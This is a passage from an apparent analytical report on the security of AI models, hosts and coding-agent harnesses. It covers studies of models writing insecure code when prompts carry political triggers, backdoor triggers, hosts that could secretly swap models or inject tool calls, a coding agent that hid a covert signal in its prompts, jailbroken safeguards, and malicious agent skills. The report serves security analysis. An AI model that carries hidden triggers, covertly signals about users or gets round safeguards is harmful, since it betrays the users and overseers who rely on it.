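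Olejnik's objection holds for a person typing into a chat window but is weaker for coding agents. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who also spoke to Fox News, pointed out that an agent automatically reads a lot of context, and a file in a government project may begin with a notice that names the agency. The harness would then supply the trigger without anyone intending it. Heim found the study credible but said the difference in security is "probably not that large in practice."

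Olejnik's second point is harder to answer. If irrelevant details about the customer change the code any model writes, then such a change in a Chinese model is not evidence that its Chinese origin is the cause.

### Who is asking also matters to other models

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested this on two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They gave each model 1,055 programming puzzles under 19 conditions. In 18 of these, the prompt also described the developer the model was helping by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender and level of experience, none of which was relevant to the puzzles.

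Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles under the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a description. Only one description, of a junior, non-binary developer from India, made a statistically significant difference by itself, lowering the rate by 3.6 points. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 36.7% under the neutral prompt to an average of 41.2% with a description. Missing answers may explain part of the rise, because the model failed to finish 275 answers under the neutral prompt, compared with between 177 and 228 for each description.

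Gupta and colleagues found no systematic effect on security. A scanner flagged only 40 issues in about 20,000 programs from Gemini and 916 in 16,117 programs from gpt-oss-120b, and nearly all were minor. The study doesn't show that American models behave as CrowdStrike says R1 does, but it isn't strong evidence that they don't, because programs that solve puzzles rarely handle passwords or payments and offer few chances for a serious flaw.

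The counts for gpt-oss-120b also show how easily a large percentage difference can arise. The neutral prompt led to 48 flagged issues, while the descriptions led to between 34 and 71. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, a larger relative increase than CrowdStrike found for Tibet, but the researchers saw no pattern in the differences.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, July 2026) comes closer to the two companies' tests, because it used tasks prone to security flaws and included Chinese models. It tested seven models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on writing code for nine such tasks, and compared neutral prompts with prompts set in eight sectors, among them defence, government and nuclear power. All the models ran on Amazon's servers. One, gpt-oss-120b, returned no usable answers.

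Across the other six models, scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from sector prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, and none of the eight sectors stood out. Rates varied more by model, from 11.6% to 16.1% among those that always produced code. R1 had a rate of only 1.8%, but it produced code for just 43% of prompts, so its figure has the same problem as Booz Allen's results, which exclude refusals.

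This result counts against the idea that any mention of government or defence makes models write worse code. It is weaker evidence about CrowdStrike's claim, since none of the prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. The main figures also combine six models, so a change in Qwen3 alone might not show in the average. The scanners also missed many vulnerabilities. When the researchers manually checked 90 programs from the six task types where the scanners had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable.

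*The Language of Security*, a study of open models, found that particular parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, also significantly affect how often a model writes insecure code. A good test of political bias therefore needs control phrases similar to the political ones in length, grammar and unfamiliarity. For "based in Tibet", a control might name a disputed region with no connection to China. All the places and groups CrowdStrike used are connected to Chinese politics except the United States and the Islamic State.

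### How political are the answers?

Political slant is easier to measure because it shows directly in a model's answers. The main official measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. It also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack, which is a separate weakness.

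In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. Because the questions had changed, these scores can't be compared directly with those from September.

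CAISI's three more recent reports on leading Chinese models give no political score, so NIST's figures describe models that developers have since replaced. CAISI (2026) measured only the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and its joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3 covers only hacking.

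Independent researchers have tested newer models. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan for its paper *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Some questions were about food or geography, and others were about human rights, elections or foreign policy. The aim was to see whether the models would bring up China's official positions when asked about somewhere else.

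The models often inserted material about China into answers about other countries. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones. The rate varied widely between models. On the most sensitive topics, GLM-5's rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. It made little difference which country the question was about, or whether that country was friendly or hostile to China. Topics such as political opposition triggered the behaviour, but questions about food did so only when they were about Taiwan.

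CEIAS tested only Chinese models, asked each question once per language, and used Claude to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a gateway whose hosts may each add their own instructions. CEIAS says the results show what an OpenRouter user might see, and that the weights alone may behave differently. *Knowing Is Not Telling* asked both Chinese and American models about communities that live on both sides of a border. It found what it calls political substitution in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Max, but not in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

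Chinese regulation is a plausible reason. CEIAS explains that a company launching a public AI service must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and its model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, but the companies probably write those questions themselves. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to train a model to react to whole topics, and little reason to check whether it also reacts to questions about Estonia.

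Building on a model sometimes removes its slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the evidence. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official framing.

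### Intent, side effect or ordinary variation?

Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers train their models to handle political subjects as the government requires. The cause of the insecure code is disputed. Someone may have planted the behaviour, it may be a side effect of the political training, or it may be variation that any change of wording produces.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It favours emergent misalignment as an explanation, a harmful version of the side effect in the bird-name experiment. If political training taught R1 to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, those words might bring out worse behaviour in general, including worse code. Heim suggests a similar explanation for Booz Allen's results and finds it "pretty implausible" that Chinese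 developers planted these particular triggers.

The details also make sabotage unlikely. R1's code for the Tibetan control system was not vulnerable in nearly three quarters of cases, so a planted backdoor would usually have failed. The triggers are also the first words that an American investigator would try, and a model that openly refuses almost half of all requests for Falun Gong gives its users a reason to distrust it. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported earlier CrowdStrike figures that also count against sabotage. The rate of flawed code was 42.1% for a project connected with the Islamic State, compared with a baseline of about 23%, according to The Decoder. The Islamic State is an enemy of many governments, so a general association with something dangerous explains this result better than a plan to harm Beijing's critics.

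A saboteur who wanted to avoid discovery might still prefer a small effect that looks like carelessness. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the same suspicion would apply to any weak model from any country. Supporting it would require evidence beyond the error rate, such as training data, internal documents or a witness, and neither company offers any.

The side-effect explanation fits the results for political phrases reasonably well. R1 refuses requests on the same subjects that seem to make its code worse, and CEIAS's results show that political training can also affect answers to questions it was not meant to cover. The explanation fits Booz Allen's main result less well. A US federal agency's request for an admin console is not a forbidden subject in China, and it is hard to see why training on Tibet or Taiwan would affect it. If it did, Kimi K2.5, which refuses about a third of China-related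 tasks, should also show a clear effect, but the government prompt did not change its code at all.

Ordinary variation is a more plausible explanation for Booz Allen's five results. They range from −18% to +130%, but four are between −20% and +20%, and all five rest on an unknown number of scored responses. Qwen3-Coder's result is too large to dismiss, but the test needs to be repeated with more runs and more control phrases before anyone can attribute the result to politics. Variation can't explain R1's refusals, but it might explain the eight-point difference for Tibet.

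An experiment could separate these explanations, but none of the studies described here ran it. Researchers would train one copy of a base model to follow China's content rules and another copy on the same amount of neutral material, then give both the same coding tasks. If only the first copy wrote worse code for customers in Tibet, the political training would be the cause.

None of them repeated CrowdStrike's test on R1 either. Booz Allen ran a similar test on a later DeepSeek model, with tasks that include the PayPal program and customers in the test that include a bank in Tibet. It reports that subjects such as Taiwanese independence led to refusals or to "noticeably more vulnerable code", but gives no figures for the code. For now, the claim that political phrases make Chinese models write insecure code depends on one company's measurements of R1 and a smaller model derived from it.

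These studies also report no confirmed case of a major Chinese developer planting a backdoor in its models' weights, but they were not designed to find one. Booz Allen's statement that the models "did not generate backdoors" refers to the programs the models wrote, not to their weights. CrowdStrike's 121 versions of a system message revealed a reaction to the word "Tibet" but would almost certainly miss a trigger like Gaperon-8B's Latin phrase.

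## What can the company that runs inference see, change or withhold?

Encryption normally protects a prompt from eavesdroppers on its way to a model on another company's computers. But the host has to read the prompt to run the model, so its software decrypts the text on arrival, computes the answer and encrypts it before sending it back. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow for everyday use with large models.

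Many hosts encrypt the data they store. This helps if someone steals a disk, but the host usually holds the keys, so it can still read the data. The host also knows which account sent each prompt, when, and from what internet address. A prompt from a coding agent may include passwords from files the agent has read.

Hosts keep logs to bill customers, fix faults, catch abuse and sometimes train new models. Once a log exists, employees may read it, a hacker may steal it and a government may demand it.

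### Changing the answer

A user who sends the prompt x expects a response y drawn from p(y | x), the probabilities that the chosen model's weights determine. The host can change x by adding hidden instructions, change p by running a cheaper model, and edit or block y before sending it, while the user sees only the final text.

Some of this is routine and useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. When they block a request to its Fable 5 model, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A less honest host could make the same switch without telling the user.

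A host may alter a model to save money. Storing each weight with fewer bits takes less memory but can make the model worse. Thomas's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* puts the memory needed for a model with 671 billion parameters at roughly 1,350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 413 at 4 bits. A host that advertised the 16-bit version but ran the 4-bit one would need less than a third of the memory.

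Customers would struggle to notice a small loss of quality. Suppose the real model answers 80% of test questions correctly and the substitute answers 77%. A customer would need about 2,900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Somewhat fewer would be enough if both models got the same questions.

A malicious host could also do anything a planted backdoor can, with much better control. It could target one customer, wait until the customer had finished testing, and stop if someone began to investigate. It could also write a tool call itself, because an ordinary harness can't tell whether the model wrote it.

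Different companies can run the same model, so its name doesn't identify which company has these powers. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026. DeepSeek also offers it through its own service, which regulators have examined more closely than the others.

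### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek stores its users' data in China. Under its privacy policy, it keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and longer if it has a legal obligation or a "legitimate business interest". It advises users not to enter sensitive personal data, but that is hard to avoid when asking about a medical problem.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open and take full control of without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it.

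This was a serious failure, but it is weak evidence of a problem specific to China. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Wiz itself drew a general lesson about AI companies that grow faster than their security. The database does confirm that DeepSeek had readable copies of its users' conversations, regardless of how well encryption had protected them in transit.

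South Korea's data protection commission examined the period from 15 January to 15 February 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, as Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the text of prompts. Volcano belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Thomas puts the number of affected users at about 1.5 million.

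DeepSeek told the commission that it had sent the data to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts on 10 April, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. The commission told it to have the prompts deleted. In Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, a Korean official noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad. DeepSeek's fault was that it had neither informed its users nor asked their permission, so the case was about consent rather than spying. It also shows that a user who trusts a host may be trusting its suppliers without knowing who they are.

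European authorities have been less successful. Italy blocked the service on 30 January 2025 after DeepSeek claimed that EU law didn't apply to it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). On 27 June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because she considered its transfers of personal data to China unlawful (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She said that Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies and that users have no effective legal remedies in China (quoted in heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*).

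Apple and Google declined to remove DeepSeek's app. The law professor Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, shares Kamp's concern but doubts her legal argument. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has special rules for transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. The EU data protection board's guidelines define a transfer as going from one organisation to another. A person who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data straight to DeepSeek, so no organisation is exporting it and those rules don't apply. DeepSeek still needs a legal basis for using the data and must keep it secure.

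The distinction matters for businesses because a European company that feeds its customers' records into DeepSeek's service is a data exporter, so the transfer rules apply to it. Thomas reaches the same conclusion about British law, and notes that the company would have to assess whether DeepSeek could keep its promises given the Chinese state's powers.

Christakis reports that Italy's block was still in force at the start of 2026. DeepSeek had appointed a representative in the EU and let European users opt out of having their data used for training. It had not offered to store their data in Europe or explained what access Chinese authorities might have.

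### Where is the host?

It is easy to tell which government has jurisdiction over DeepSeek's own service because the company, its owners and the servers named in its policy are all in China. Other hosts may be incorporated in one country, keep their servers in another and have owners in a third.

The location of the servers determines whose police can enter the building and seize the machines. The operator's country of incorporation determines which courts can most easily give it orders or fine it. Ownership determines who can instruct the operator's managers and engineers, and so which government might reach the data by pressuring the parent company.

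Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs a data centre in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary. The servers and the operator are both in Germany, so German and EU law apply in full. But the owner is in China, where the government can press it to obtain data from Frankfurt. If an American cloud company has the same arrangement, the servers and operator are still in Germany, but the owner is within reach of American courts and intelligence agencies. Both companies can truthfully advertise that customers' data stay in Germany. If either ran its data centre without a subsidiary, the operator would be foreign too.

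How much ownership matters depends on what the parent company can do in practice. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China. The case largely concerned employees in China who could remotely open data that TikTok stored elsewhere. A buyer should therefore ask whether the parent's engineers can log in, install software updates or use the encryption keys. Amazon set up its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg with German subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU, which should limit everyday access from its Seattle headquarters. But Amazon still owns it, and an owner can replace managers who refuse its instructions.

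The location of the servers also affects who can physically reach them. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, explain that more than 90% of the world's public data centres rent space to several companies at once. An American host may have a Chinese company's servers in the next rack, and local contractors who maintain the equipment could tamper with it. They don't describe a case of this happening to an AI host, but the risk exists even when the operator and its owner are trustworthy.

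### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask organisations and citizens for the help they need, and the law doesn't require a court order. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 lets people report abuses to a higher authority. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

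Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, but these take place inside the government. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. DeepSeek could therefore be fined in China for obeying a European court order to hand over a user's chats.

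Lawyers disagree about how far the intelligence law extends. In 2018, Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission a declaration by lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that the law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Defenders of this reading also point out that Article 7 is a general statement of duty, limited by the words "in accordance with law". Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, found the declaration unconvincing. He thinks a statute's wording is a poor guide to what the Chinese government can make a company do, because a company that refuses can't count on independent courts to protect it.

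Clarke's argument seems stronger for a buyer. Even if Zhong Lun is right about subsidiaries, the law plainly covers the parent company and its engineers in China. The German subsidiary's legal position would protect customers only if nobody in China could access the data. None of this is evidence that Beijing has asked DeepSeek or any other AI host for foreigners' prompts, though such a request would probably be secret.

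### What American law allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid American order, even if the data are stored abroad. A company that hosts AI models for the public probably counts as such a provider. To read messages, investigators usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. The act is for criminal investigations and doesn't give the government general access to a host's records.

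The act lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States government. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements. Elsewhere, a provider has to rely on courts' willingness to respect other countries' laws. Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, so an American host in Frankfurt could have to choose which law to break. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France to guarantee under oath that the company would never hand over French citizens' data without the French authorities' consent. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

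One dispute is whether the act covers foreign companies. The US Justice Department maintains that it applies to any provider under the jurisdiction of American courts, including a foreign one that does enough business in the United States. On that view, the Chinese company with the data centre in Frankfurt could receive an American warrant too. Another dispute is over the meaning of "control". If only a European subsidiary holds the keys, its American parent can argue that it doesn't control the data, but a court might answer that the parent could order the subsidiary to comply.

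Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect the communications of non-Americans outside the United States for foreign intelligence, and to compel service providers to help. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government may not deliberately target Americans, although it does collect their messages to foreign targets. Providers can challenge a demand in the same court, but they normally can't tell the customer about it.

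In April 2024, Congress widened Section 702's definition of a provider to include most companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Critics said this could cover ordinary landlords and office cleaners, while the government said it needed to close a narrow gap. A company that hosts AI models seems to qualify under either reading. The same act set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, though annual approvals already in force could last longer. Coverage depends on the target's location rather than the data's, so storing prompts in Frankfurt offers no clear protection if an American company can retrieve them.

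The EU's highest court struck down a data-sharing arrangement with the United States in 2020, partly because of the US government's powers under Section 702. The European Commission approved a replacement in 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025. The EU has never approved a similar arrangement with China.

The American laws give a customer more protection than the Chinese ones, since a judge has to approve most demands for data in criminal cases and companies regularly fight the government in court. But a German ministry worried about foreign intelligence agencies can't solve the problem by switching from a Chinese host to an American one, because Section 702 exists to let the US government collect information about foreigners.

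### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government can also order a host to stop serving its customers. The clearest example so far involves an American company and the American government.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. On 12 June, a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

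The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding but obeyed it. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the decision came 18 days after the shutdown. Most customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

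The damage was limited because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, or to a competitor's. A company whose product worked only with Fable 5 would have been hurt more. Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft didn't help, since Anthropic had to restore access on their clouds as well. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

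The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For a customer in Brazil or Germany, this is the same kind of risk that Americans see in a Chinese host, because a foreign government can end the service overnight without having to explain why.

### What does a no-retention contract prove?

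Many businesses ask a host to sign a zero data retention agreement, in which the host promises to delete prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. If the host keeps the promise, a hacker or government that gains access later finds none of them. A company that sends 1,000 prompts a day to a host with a 30-day log has about 30,000 prompts exposed at any time. Without a log, an intruder can get only the prompts and answers processed during the intrusion.

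Zero data retention agreements can be valuable. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with these agreements. Until the obligation ended that September, OpenAI had to preserve conversations that ordinary users had deleted.

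But the contract is only a promise by the host. The customer can't inspect the host's computers to check that the promise is kept, and the host still has the text in readable form while it runs the model. A government might also order the host to start copying a customer's prompts. The customer can sue if the host breaks the contract, but how much that helps depends on the country.

Hosts can also change how long they keep customers' data. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who had used its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft without retention. It argued that a skilled attacker can spread a hacking operation over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in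 September after businesses objected.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets customers store the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the logs for signs of misuse, but they send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero retention for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company may withdraw this option and that, even with zero retention, its classifiers check all traffic as it arrives.

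### What does confidential computing prove?

Confidential computing tries to replace part of the promise with a technical check. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's AI chips, can run software in a protected area that the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending a prompt, the customer asks for an attestation, a signed statement about the software in that area. In simplified form, it is:

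A = Sign(k; H(software), n, e)

Here k is a secret signing key inside the chip, which the manufacturer vouches for. H(software) is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The customer has just chosen the random number n, so the host can't reuse an old attestation. The public encryption key e has a matching private key that exists only in the protected area. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and encrypts the prompt with e. The host's ordinary systems then handle only encrypted text.

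If attestation works, the customer knows that a genuine chip is running a particular program. If the fingerprint also covers the weights, the host can't secretly substitute a cheaper model. This is much stronger evidence than a contract, but it doesn't show that the program is harmless. A program that saves every prompt can still have a valid fingerprint, so someone needs to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program the host is running. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones, so that outside researchers can inspect it.

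The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from systems with Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge attestations. They could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

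Confidential computing protects well against a curious employee or a hacker who breaks in over the network. It protects less well against a host that a government has ordered to help, because the host owns the building and can give that government's engineers as much time with the machines as they need. It also doesn't stop the host from turning off the server, even if it keeps the host from reading any prompts.

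## What does control of the agent harness add?

A host sees only what the user's software sends it, but a coding agent's harness usually runs on the programmer's own computer with the programmer's permissions, so it can open files that are never included in a prompt.

The harness controls which files and messages the model receives, which tools the model can request, and which tool calls run without the user's approval. It also controls what it saves for the next session. Some of its functions don't involve the model, such as setting which server receives the requests, what usage data go back to the harness's developer, and when the harness updates itself.

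The developer can change these decisions after a customer has approved the product. Willison (2026) recorded two such changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, neither of which required new model weights. Since version 2.1.277, released in September, it has read instructions from AGENTS.md if a folder has no CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic also changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", which lets the program approve many actions without asking the user.

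A harness can do harm in the same ways as any other program. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Assistants Secretly Copying All Code to China* (2026) discusses two AI extensions for code editors, ChatGPT – 中文版 and ChatMoss. They could copy up to 50 files at a time, including passwords, and they built a profile of each user's employer and projects. The copying didn't depend on which model answered the user's questions.

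Carelessness can have similar results. In February 2026, the security company Check Point published several flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. One allowed a malicious project to run commands before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the project. Another let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's requests, which could send the user's access key to an attacker.

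### A Chinese editor with American models

ByteDance's code editor Trae, launched in early 2025, combined a Chinese harness with American weights. It offered free use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Unveiling Trae*, by the security firm Unit 221B, examines traffic the firm intercepted from the macOS version of Trae in March 2025. Trae contacted at least five ByteDance domains and kept sending reports when nobody was using it. Unit 221B says it sent them about every 30 seconds, but the firm's published log shows roughly one a minute. Trae also identified each computer by a code that was derived from the hardware and stayed the same if the user reinstalled the program. ByteDance could turn features on or off remotely, without releasing an update.

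It is less clear whether Trae collected source code. Unit 221B saw complete files moving between parts of the program on the same computer, but couldn't tell whether the compressed or encrypted reports to ByteDance contained any of them. The internal traffic is weak evidence of spying, because editors routinely pass whole documents to the component that suggests code. But some code had to leave the computer whenever a user asked Claude about it. Trae provided the models for free, so ByteDance was presumably also a gateway that forwarded these requests through its own Anthropic account and could read them on the way.

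A second researcher turned off usage reporting and found that Trae then contacted ByteDance more often. According to *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*, the program still sent hardware details, permanent identifiers, the time spent in the editor and the types of files in use. Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reports about 500 calls totaling 26 megabytes in seven minutes. That averages about 52 kilobytes per call, enough to hold a source file, but the researcher didn't list source code among the data sent.

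ByteDance replied in July 2025, according to Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code*. It changed the setting's description to say that the switch controls only the reporting built into VS Code, the Microsoft editor on which Trae is based. Trae's other tools would continue to report. This confirmed the researcher's main complaint, that switching the setting off did not stop all reporting. The researcher had also accused ByteDance of muting people who discussed tracking on its Discord server, but later traced the muting to a filter for the word "tokens", apparently meant to block talk of cryptocurrency.

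ByteDance distributed Trae through a subsidiary in Singapore, and Unit 221B traced the servers to the United States and Singapore. ByteDance's engineers could still change the program on every user's machine so, as with hosting, the location of the servers doesn't show who controls the product.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported regions, including China, wherever they operate, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) reported in November that Trae had stopped offering Claude and would rely on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Both analyses of Trae predate this switch, but Trae's reporting and remote controls were part of the editor, so removing Claude would not have removed them.

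The same restrictions encouraged the opposite combination. According to Jin Daily AI Trivia's *China’s AI Ban by Claude* (2025), the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) invited Claude's customers to switch to its GLM models by changing the address their software sent requests to. A programmer who did this in Claude Code would be using an American harness with Chinese weights on a Chinese host.

### American agents in China

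Users later discovered that Claude Code treated them differently if they changed that address. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) took apart version 2.1.196 and found a hidden signal in the prompt's date line. If the address was not Anthropic's own, Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address was on a concealed list that included Chinese companies and resellers, and whether the address contained a name such as "deepseek".

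Claude Code recorded the results through its choice of slashes or hyphens in the date and its choice among four almost identical apostrophes. That gives eight possible versions of the line, or three bits of information. Because the signal was part of the prompt, it would reach Anthropic only if the server at the other address forwarded the text. Thereallo thought this was meant to catch unauthorised resellers and companies that train their own models on Claude's output. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature", but criticised Anthropic for hiding it in a program that requires so much trust.

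An Anthropic employee confirmed that purpose and called the feature an experiment that began in March, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. Alibaba classified Claude Code as high-risk software and planned to ban it at work from 10 July, according to Yicai's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*. It told employees to use its own coding platform, Qoder, instead. Security may not have been Alibaba's only motive, since the company sells a competing product and Anthropic had accused it the month before of illicitly copying Claude's abilities.

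On 8 July, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code. The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the program could send users' locations and identity-related information to remote servers without consent. The ministry told users to uninstall it or upgrade to a version without the code. Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and described the code as a measure against abuse, according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026).

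The complaint about consent seems fair, because Claude Code passed on information about its users in a form they were unlikely to notice. But a backdoor in ordinary software usually gives someone access to the computer, and the signal Thereallo found did not. The ministry's description of location data is also broader than Thereallo's evidence, which showed a check for two time zones.

Chinese authorities have also restricted an agent that isn't American. In March 2026, they warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). OpenClaw automates tasks on a user's machine, and its developer is Austrian (Tom's Hardware, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*). Official advice published by the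 World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, recommended stronger network controls, strict management of plugin sources and prompt security updates, all of which would make sense for an agent from any country.

### Skills and tool servers

Plugins bring more suppliers into the harness layer. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill as a small package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that other people can publish for an agent to use. A tool server is a separate program that gives the harness extra tools, such as a tool for searching a company's email. A user might carefully choose an agent from a trusted company and then install skills published by a dozen people they don't know.

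In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers exploited this on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Any account more than a week old could publish there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Automated accounts inflated the malicious skills' download counts and reviews, and one skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate that attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the total. Removing a skill from the marketplace did not delete the copies people had already installed.

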